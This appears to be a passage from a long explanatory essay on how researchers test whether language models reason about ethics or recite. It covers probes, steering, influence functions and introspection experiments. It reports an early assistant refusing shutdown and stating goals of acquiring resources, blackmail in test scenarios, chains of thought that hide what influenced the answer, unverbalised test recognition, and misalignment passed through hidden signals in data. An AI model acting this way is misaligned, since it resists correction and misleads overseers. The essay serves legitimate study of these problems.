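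Testers could find out whether a model's ethical objection to blackmail affects its decision by varying how much harm the blackmail would do. In one version, Kyle's wife already knows about the affair and has forgiven him. In another, he would probably lose custody of his children if the affair were exposed. If the model blackmails him less often as the harm increases, its objection has some influence, even if far too little. If the rate stays the same while the model keeps writing that blackmail is unethical, the objection has no influence on its decision.

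## What measurements inside the model show

Varying the harm that blackmail would do can show whether a model's ethical objection influences its decision, but not how. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also inspect and alter the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Their experiments provide good evidence that models represent moral concepts, and some evidence that models can report on their own internal states. They provide much less evidence about whether models use moral concepts to reason.

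### Probes

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which a series of layers then updates one after another. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from an activation, such as whether a story involves deception. The most common kind calculates a score

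s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. To compute w · h, we multiply each number in h by the matching weight and add up the results. The probability of deception is then 1 / (1 + e^−s). Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled stories, without changing the model.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training produced w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2. A story about a forged signature has the activation (3, 1), so s = 1.8 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.6 and the probe's probability of deception is 65%. A story about a late train has the activation (1, 0.5), so s = 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 = −1 and the probability is 27%. We can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further an activation lies in that direction, the higher the probe's probability that the story involves deception.

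### Does the model use the information?

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. In the triage case, a probe could probably recover both the doctors' error rate and the hospital's name, since the model has just read them, even if the model was about to recite its usual paragraph on human oversight.

The probe may also have learned the distinction itself instead of detecting it in the model. With 4,096 weights, it can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred stories, even a random one. Researchers therefore test it on new stories, but this may not be enough if those share words with the old ones. To deal with this, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019, giving each word a random label and checking how well a probe could learn those labels. For moral stories, a tester could assign random labels to verbs such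 as "steal", "lie" and "promise", then test the probe on new sentences containing them. If it predicts the random labels as well as it predicts right and wrong, it may only be telling the verbs apart.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the answer. *Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along a given direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is h − (v · h)v. In the example above, w has length 1, and the forged-signature story has a component of 2.6 along it. Removing this component leaves (1.44, −1.08). If the model still condemns the forgery for being deceptive, its answer did not depend on that direction, although the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

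*Steering* adds some of the direction instead, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding 2v to the late-train story gives (2.2, 2.1), which raises the probe's estimate from 27% to 73%. If the model now accuses the railway of lying, the direction can influence its verdicts. But steering can push an activation further than any ordinary text would, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the direction normally has this influence. A tester can reduce this problem by copying in an activation from another version of the case, such as one where the doctors' error rate is 40%, because the model produces that activation when it reads that figure.

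### Moral foundations as directions

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applies these methods to the five foundations of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It covers seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. The researchers started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a man snickering at a bald cancer patient. They had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, and human experts reviewed these. The final set had about 200 scenarios for each foundation and a similar number in which someone breaks a social convention but not a moral rule.

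For each foundation, they averaged the activations at the last token of its scenarios and subtracted the average for the contrasting scenarios. They scaled the difference to length 1 and used it as the direction for that foundation. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activation lay along each direction. They hadn't used the labels to construct the directions, so this checks whether directions derived from tidy scenarios also work on ordinary writing.

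The directions were present in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. Since base models have had no post-training, the directions must have come from learning to predict text. This is good evidence against the idea that post-training gives a model a moral vocabulary with no underlying representation of moral concepts.

The study calls the directions "highly separable", which is too strong because the distributions overlap a great deal. The gap between posts about a foundation and the social-norm baseline ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, measured at whichever layer gave the largest gap. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen post about the foundation would outscore a baseline post about 69% of the time at the top of that range and 55% at the bottom, compared with 50% by chance. Reddit posts are messy and the last token may be a poor summary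 of them, so the models may distinguish the foundations better than these figures suggest.

Post-training changed the directions unevenly. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, while all five gaps shrank in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers measured these changes at the layer where the base model had its largest gap. This biases the comparison towards decreases, because the post-trained model's largest gap might be at another layer, so the increases are more reliable than the decreases. Post-training also made the directions more consistent in both Llama models. In the smaller one, the share of layers where moral posts scored below the baseline fell from 33% to 4%.

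To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the models by pushing activations along each direction while the models filled in a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell almost in proportion to the push. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology in the way that research on people would predict. The directions can therefore affect what a model endorses, as well as let a researcher recognise the subject.

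This doesn't show that the model is reasoning, though. A model that only recited stock text about fairness would need such directions too, because it would first have to recognise that a question is about fairness. Pushing a model towards loyalty could make it agree with statements about loyalty just by making the topic more prominent.

The study's breakdown of the directions gives some support to this explanation. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a few active features out of many thousands. Some of the features they linked to care respond to graphic suffering, but another responds to descriptions of low-calorie food. The authority features include one for organisational charts and one for job titles such as "assistant professor", and the fairness features include one for the quality of scientific evidence. These subjects tend to appear near a moral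 concern in text, but many involve no moral judgment.

A stronger test would use pairs of cases on the same subject. For example, a manager could read an employee's messages with informed consent in one story and without it in the other. If a direction distinguishes the two stories, and removing it makes the model judge them alike, the model is using consent to reach its verdict. The moral foundations study did not test cases like this. It also measured answers from the models' first-token probabilities, so it does not show what happens when they write out their reasoning.

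### Moral verdicts without human labels

Base models also seem to contain more information about right and wrong than their answers to direct questions show. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested this with four base models and an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. The algorithm labels a set of moral claims as true or false without using human answers. It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes new ones and revises old ones. It favours labels that the model can predict from all the other labelled claims, and it penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

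For every model, the resulting labels matched people's judgments on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Llama 3.1 8B had done only slightly better than chance when asked directly. The labels were also more accurate than the answers of the models' post-trained chat versions. When Alizadeh and colleagues trained base models on these labels, the models did about as well on this benchmark as ones trained on human labels, and slightly better in three of the four cases.

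They conclude that base models have "latent moral reasoning capacities". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the models have learned which acts people approve of. A model that is reciting can also produce familiar verdicts, so its agreement with crowd workers on familiar acts mostly measures how well it has learned those verdicts. Both benchmarks were public before developers trained these models, so the training text may have included some of the cases with their answers.

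A second benchmark gave similar results. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense judgments, such as whether it was wrong to feed expired meat to a neighbour's dog, but only from 49% to 60% on questions that required comparing the pleasantness of two experiences. Llama 3.1 8B reached 86% on the commonsense judgments and 60% on the comparisons. The method worked best when the model had to judge an act and worst when it had to compare outcomes. A model with stored verdicts and little ability to weigh them would produce this pattern, though the comparisons may simply be harder to label.

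Alizadeh and colleagues also report that the algorithm reduced social bias. They paired 38 statements about human rights with 213 identities and counted how often a model denied that a group had a right. The average error rate fell from 12.0% for the base models to 4.1%. But the right answer to all 8,094 statements is apparently "true", and an algorithm that looks for mutually predictable labels will tend to give similar statements the same label. It could remove most of the errors by labeling almost every statement "true", so the drop, though useful, is not evidence that moral reasoning improved.

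### Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

A chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, may record how the model reached its verdict, or it may justify a verdict already reached. Samway and colleagues compared reasoning written before a choice with reasoning written after it, but that comparison can't show which sentences affected the choice.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at various points and made it answer immediately. In other runs, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. These changes often altered the answer on algebra word problems but hardly ever did on easy school science questions, so the model must have been able to answer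 the science questions without the written reasoning. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written.

None of these tasks was a moral dilemma, and it isn't obvious which kind of task a dilemma resembles. The models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study usually gave the same verdict whether they wrote their explanation before or after it. They may have reached a verdict before writing anything, or the written reasoning may have confirmed a sound first judgment.

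An experiment on the triage case could help separate these. Suppose a model writes that involving doctors leaves 60 fewer seriously ill patients waiting, and then recommends keeping the doctors. A tester changes "fewer" to "more" and lets the model continue. If it still recommends the doctors on the grounds that they protect the seriously ill, that sentence did not influence the recommendation. The tester would also need to remove the original figures from the prompt, because the model might otherwise notice the error and correct it without saying so.

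In 2023, Turpin and colleagues studied a topic closer to ethics, social stereotypes. They gave models ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence pointing to one of them, and then swapped the evidence between the two. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. The models often blamed the same person both times, in line with a stereotype. They justified this by weighing the evidence differently in each version, and their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

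Training models to reason has not solved this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

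A chain of thought can omit one influence and still include reasoning that affected the answer. A model might consider the question properly and give the professor's opinion some extra weight without writing this down. But a reader who sees three paragraphs about patient safety can't assume that patient safety decided the answer, because the deciding factor might have been a remark in the prompt that the hospital's director prefers human oversight.

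Written reasoning may be less useful as evidence in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This could make recitation harder to detect, because a model may give a short, generic answer after careful reasoning it didn't write out, or write careful reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

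### Repeating a fact and believing it

A related problem is how to tell whether a model believes something or merely repeats it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* by planting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods: stating the fact in the prompt, editing particular parameters, and training on synthetic documents that treated the fact as true. They then looked for three signs of belief.

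*Generality* means the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. *Robustness* means the model keeps the belief under pressure. They told the model someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had another model argue with it for four turns. For the third sign, they used probes to check whether the model's *internal representation* of the fact resembled that of a true statement.

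Synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that passed the first two tests, unless the fact was absurd. Parameter editing did badly throughout. When a fact was stated in the prompt, the models used it in related tasks but abandoned it when challenged. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, still classified most of these facts as true, so a tester who used only that probe would have mistaken them for beliefs.

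Slocum and colleagues therefore added a stricter probe. They trained it on planted false facts, planted true facts and ordinary facts, then tested whether it could classify a fact left out of its training. It detected most planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones planted through synthetic documents. They point out that a model could represent a planted fact differently from other facts and still believe it, for example because synthetic documents use more words that express surprise.

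Whether a model treated a claim as true sometimes depended on the question. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used this law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Similarly, a model can state an ethical principle in conversation but fail to apply it when filling in a police form.

In a test with Qwen3-32B, extending the chain of thought to as many as 1,200 tokens also had no consistent effect on the planted beliefs. Models rarely reversed a belief, true or false, once they had stated it early in their reasoning. If the same is true of moral verdicts, asking a model to think for longer will often produce a longer defence of its first answer.

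Slocum and colleagues tested beliefs rather than values, but two of their tests, for generality and robustness, seem easy to adapt. To test the generality of a model's commitment to human oversight, testers could ask it to write the triage software, leaving ethics out of the request, and check whether the program lets a doctor raise a patient's urgency. Robustness is harder to interpret. A model ought to give up a false belief about ovens when shown good evidence, and it ought to stop recommending oversight if the doctors turn out to make matters worse. A model that never changes its answer might be deeply committed to the principle, or it might be repeating a slogan. Testers would have to challenge it with both good and bad arguments and see whether it can tell them apart.

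### Planting a thought and asking about it

A model's statements about itself are hard to check because nobody knows its actual internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a Claude model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and used the difference as a direction for "all caps". He then steered the model with this direction while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

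In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. With no injection, it said it detected nothing. Opus 4 and 4.1 were among the most successful models tested, and they detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own output. It must also have registered the state as a state, beyond being inclined to produce a particular word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

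The second condition applies the sensitivity test to self-description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it would say the same whatever was going on inside it, because developers trained it to.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so Claude's answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state. The second answer was still false, since Claude had not chosen the word, which shows that a report can depend on internal states and be wrong.

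*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates where this ability comes from, mostly using the open model Gemma 3 27B. The base version claimed to detect an injected thought in 42% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one, so its reports were uninformative. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning did not fix this. False alarms almost disappeared only after direct preference optimisation, while some correct detections remained. Post-training therefore gave these models a limited ability to report injected thoughts.

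It also seems to suppress the reports. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. They ablated the direction associated with refusal in Gemma, which raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If the ablation had only made the model more likely to say yes, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose less, from 4.6% to 24.1%, so in most of the extra detections the model did not name the concept correctly.

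A stock answer can hide information that a model could have reported. If a model has learned to say that it has no inner states, a developer can learn little from its denial about whether it has noticed one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gives a small-scale example. In its simplest set-up, injecting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model still almost always answered "no".

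These experiments are far from answering the questions developers care about most. Noticing an injected concept such as "bread" is much simpler than recognising a tendency to sabotage a research project, which might not show up in any single activation. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and may invent the details they add, such as how the thought feels. Even so, concept injection is one of the few methods that can detect when a model gives the same account of itself after the facts about it have changed.

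### Turning activations into text

Probes can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation by training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so descriptions that preserve more of the activation's information score higher.

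Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. It could also be useful for the blackmail experiments, where researchers had to rely on what the model wrote to judge whether it believed the situation was real.

But the training does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description can be checked only against the reconstruction. The describer is also a language model trained on the same human writing as the model it describes, so it could have the same facsimile problem it is meant to solve. A description of Claude weighing a patient's autonomy against the risk of harm may reflect what was in the activation, or it may reflect what people usually write about medical dilemmas.

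A tester can treat such a description as a hypothesis and test it another way. If the description mentions autonomy, removing the patient's refusal from the case should change both the description and the model's verdict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, once aimed mainly at a complete account of how a model works. It now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly because written reasoning may reveal less. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the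 most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

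## Tracing answers to training text

Measurements inside a model can show that it represents a concept such as consent, but not where it learned a particular answer. If a model recited the answer, some of its training text should contain the same wording, or at least the same verdict. Researchers have looked for such text in two ways. *Text matching* finds parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. *Influence functions* estimate how much a training text raised or lowered the probability of an answer, even if the two have no words in common.

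Both methods require access to the training data, so the evidence comes from a few open models and from studies that developers ran on their own models.

### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all the text the model was trained on. It works for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can search this text in seconds because it uses an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it.

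For each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that starts there, stays within one sentence, and also occurs in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps only one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, so at most 23 in an answer of 450 tokens. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by relevance.

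When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, for example, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show the document caused the model to write those words. The model could have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, or put it together itself.

A missing match can also mislead, because changing one word splits a long match into two shorter ones. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when names in the code had changed, OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets because they rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first far less often than another method did. Exact matching has the same problem with ethical boilerplate. "The association should be transparent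 with applicants about how the system works" and "The bank should be transparent with borrowers about how the system works" follow one template, but a search for exact matches finds only the fragments they share.

### Moral answers from an open model

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search on 26,382 English answers from OLMo-2-32B. The model had to reason step by step about moral cases from published datasets before judging whether an act was permissible. The researchers found that about 3.1% of the tokens in its answers matched training text word for word. The share was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so the model did not seem to succeed by copying more. They conclude that it draws abstract patterns from many sources instead of reproducing memorised judgments.

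The 3.1% that Farid and colleagues report may be the number of matches per token, not the share of tokens that match. They call their measure "span density" and cap it at 0.05, and in OLMoTrace this cap limits the number of matches per token. If 3.1% is also a count, there are about three matches for every hundred tokens, and with matches of eight tokens each, about a quarter of the text would be word-for-word training text. If 3.1% is instead the share of tokens that match, the model cannot have copied most of its answers.

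The totals fit this second interpretation better. The study found about 166,000 matches in roughly 33,400 answers across all languages, or about five per answer. Five is 3.1% of 160, a plausible number of tokens for a short answer. Five matches of eight tokens would make up 3.1% of an answer only if it had about 1,300 tokens, and the tool could have kept 65 matches for an answer that long. The cap would also help explain why right and wrong answers scored alike, since it applied equally to both.

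The search may also have missed the most familiar phrases. Farid and colleagues set a frequency limit of 10,000, which presumably excluded phrases that occur more often than that in the training data. The search also favors rare words, which makes it less likely to find stock phrases, at least short ones. With these settings, it is much better at finding a distinctive sentence copied from a blog than a phrase like "it is important to consider".

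Farid and colleagues report that 86% of the matching text was in the model's step-by-step reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. They take this as evidence that the model had not memorised its decisions. But a decision is usually only a word or two, which is too short for the tool to keep as a match. A model could also have memorised a verdict from a published test and then defended it in new words.

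Other results suggest that the answers shared a lot of wording. One textbook page on ethical decision-making matched 10,923 times, and a debate page about utilitarianism matched 10,278 times. A single page can match that often only if the answers keep repeating the same phrases. Some of these phrases may have come from the test itself, since the matches included wording repeated from the prompt and set phrases such as "Step 1:". Others were terms from ethical theory, which were most common on questions that invoked a theory.

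Pretraining data supplied 96.4% of the documents retrieved for English answers, and post-training data supplied 2.8%. But post-training data makes up only about 0.05% of all the documents, so it appeared roughly 50 times as often as its size would predict. This overrepresentation fits the idea that models learn much of their explanatory style from sample conversations, though any text written by an assistant will resemble other such text anyway.

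### Different verdicts, similar arguments

The same study compared 13 models in six languages. When Farid and colleagues translated a set of cases, the models often gave different verdicts in different languages. On another set, with human judgments collected separately in each language, the models agreed with people most in English (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) and least in Arabic (0.47) and Hindi (0.32).

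The reasons varied less. Farid and colleagues used a language model to label the ethical theories behind the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average results. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's wellbeing, was the most common theory in five of the six languages, while the Hindi explanations appealed more to duty. The explanations also went through similar stages in all six languages, such as identifying the problem and applying an ethical principle.

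One explanation is that the model learned a general way of reasoning and applies it in every language. But if similar arguments support different verdicts on the same case, the arguments may not determine the verdicts. The model could be fitting a standard explanation to whatever answer it reaches. It could also be reasoning properly but reaching a different verdict because it partly misunderstood the case, which seems quite likely in Hindi.

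Text matching can't show which of these explanations is right. Most of the matching documents were in the same language as the answer, so Farid and colleagues argue that similar reasoning can develop from different training texts. But they traced texts in OLMo's training data and compared reasoning in Qwen. Translations of one textbook chapter would also count as different texts, even though they could teach the same template.

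### How influence functions work

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if a training text counted slightly more. The direct way to find out would be to add another copy of the text and train the model again, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of texts. The estimate uses the finished model instead:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

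Here z is the training text, θ stands for the model's parameters, f is usually the logarithm of the answer's probability, and L is the penalty for predicting the text badly. A gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter.

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), gives the effect of each parameter on the penalty for this text. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the penalty, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The *curvature* H measures how quickly the average penalty on all the training texts would rise if the parameters moved. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters would sharply raise the penalty on other texts, so the inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated movement smaller. The first term, ∇f(θ), converts this movement into a change in the answer's probability. With N training texts, adding one more copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N.

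Suppose a toy model has one parameter, θ, and predicts only whether the machine in a story resists being switched off. It assigns resistance the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It is trained on 100 stories, and the machine resists in 20 of them, so training gives p = 0.2. We want to know how adding one more story in which the machine resists would change log p.

- The slope of log p is 1 − p = 0.8.
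- The curvature of the average penalty is p(1 − p) = 0.16.
- The slope of the penalty for a story of resistance, −log p, is −0.8.

The influence is −0.8 × (1/0.16) × (−0.8) = 4, so the extra story should raise log p by about 4/100 = 0.04. Retraining on 101 stories, 21 of them with resistance, gives p = 21/101 and raises log p by 0.039. For a story in which the machine accepts shutdown, the slope of the penalty is +0.2 and the influence is −1. The estimated change in log p is −0.01, also very close to the true change.

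For a real model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, for example by treating the layers as independent. The formula also assumes that training has found a single best setting of the parameters, which is not true of large models. In practice, the scores estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining.

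### A plea to stay switched on

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first paper to use this method on what a model says about AI safety. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, took their examples from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. When asked whether it consented to being shut down after an experiment, the assistant refused, saying it enjoyed "living and learning". It also wrote a plan for making paperclips without limit, and in another conversation it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources.

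The paperclip plan echoes a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful machine pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense. Grosse and colleagues searched part of the pretraining data for the texts that most increased the probability of each answer. They did this for models of several sizes, and the table compares the largest and smallest models.

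| Answer | Top texts, 52 billion parameters | Top texts, 810 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing shutdown | Mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, often with a wish to survive | Passages with words such as "continue" and "existing", including one about Anglican bishops |
| Paperclip plan | Almost entirely articles on catastrophic AI risk, many about the paperclip scenario | Mostly unrelated texts with shared words, including one that repeats "paper" over and over |
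| Becoming superintelligent | Almost entirely articles on catastrophic AI risk, including one about a coffee-fetching robot that disables its off switch | Mostly unrelated texts with shared words, including one about surviving against hostile players in a video game |

The text that most influenced the large model's refusal was a scene in which the crew is about to leave behind Hal, Arthur C. Clarke's fictional ship's computer. Another highly ranked text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, watched by a snake.

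Grosse and colleagues found no nearly identical sentences in the training data for any of the three answers. To check that their method could detect copying, they also traced six famous passages, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The top texts always contained the exact words of the passage.

Translation gave further evidence that the large model had learned more than the wording. When Grosse and colleagues translated the refusal into Korean and Turkish, the top English texts had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model but a clear influence in the largest, although they shared hardly any words with the translations.

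The results also depended on which layers the researchers included. For the answer about superintelligence, the top text in the upper third of the large model's layers was a management passage about organisations that "survive and thrive", a phrase that also appears in the answer. In the middle third, the top text was the article about the coffee robot. A model can apparently draw on a phrase in some layers and an idea in others at the same time.

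### Imitation without copying

Grosse and colleagues think the assistant was imitating, at a fairly abstract level, how certain characters behave. They consider this a simpler explanation than that it had planned how to survive, because the most influential training texts showed no sign of complex planning. But they call that absence only weak evidence against planning. If a model had learned to plan from a great many texts, each might have too little influence to rank near the top.

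An imitated plea could be recitation, as could blackmail that follows a familiar plot. The influence scores show that scenes from science fiction made the reply more likely, but not whether the reply would have changed if, for example, the experiment had been dangerous or the person asking had no authority to end it.

A story about Hal could raise the probability of any reply that fits a conversation about shutdown, including "I consent". To find which texts made the assistant refuse instead of agreeing, researchers could therefore use the difference between the log-probabilities of refusing and consenting as f. If science fiction still ranked highest, it would have made refusing more likely relative to consenting. If it no longer ranked highly, the model may only have learned from it how such conversations sound.

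The method has other limits. Grosse and colleagues traced answers only to pretraining text, although the assistant had also been post-trained, and they could search only a fraction of that text. They also found that a text had much less influence when its phrases came in the reverse order of the question and answer. In an invented example, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" had much more influence than a version that began with Pfaff's name. A story in which a machine pleads for its life before anyone mentions the off switch might therefore score too low.

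Later work has shown why a highly ranked text isn't necessarily an important cause. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model to its training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

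The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues looked for clusters of influential tokens and discouraged the model from learning them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. So influence scores can reveal an effective change to training that a list of top documents may not. Nobody seems to have done a similar check on the science fiction behind the shutdown plea.

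### Learning a procedure in mathematics

The evidence that models learn general methods from their training text is better for mathematics. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were about things like the height of the tallest mountain, while the reasoning questions involved calculations like (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

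Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions in the 500 most influential documents, and to 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They often found a method instead. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

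Documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope question also tended to influence their answers to slope questions with different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no calculation, so a shared topic or format can't explain most of it. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure and applied it, which is much closer to reasoning than to looking up an answer.

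The missing answers are weaker evidence than the correlations. When Ruis and colleagues searched more widely in their sample, they found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, so there was little for the models to retrieve. They found individual steps for 13 of the 20, but the documents containing those steps were not among the most influential. The sample also covered only a small part of the training data, so rare documents with the answers could have been outside it, though Ruis and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for such simple sums.

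Ethics has procedures too, such as checking whether the people who bear a risk had a say in it. If documents that apply this procedure to medical trials also influenced a model's answer about testing driverless cars, that would suggest the model had learned something it can use in new cases.

But the correlation that Ruis and colleagues found would be ambiguous in AI ethics, where a pattern that indicates a method in mathematics might indicate boilerplate. A guideline that recommends transparency, fairness and human oversight could influence answers about hospitals, banks and schools similarly. Researchers would need control questions on which the usual advice is irrelevant, such as the factory that uses software to sort bolts. If the guideline influences the answer about bolts just as much, the model is probably responding to the topic.

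### Traits from text that never mentions them

Text can influence a model's answers even when a reader wouldn't recognise it as relevant, so the search for sources described so far can miss it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the required format and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal much more often, although its training text never mentioned them.

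Misalignment, a more serious trait, also passed from teacher to student when the student trained on numbers the teacher had generated, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with step-by-step mathematical reasoning, although they kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Language models that inspected the data could not reliably find the hidden traits.

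The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, or at least a common starting point in training. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small amount d, and J describes how a model's outputs on number sequences respond to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The part of this step in the direction of d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the teacher's parameters also produce the liking for owls.

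*Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that more complex traits need further research.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

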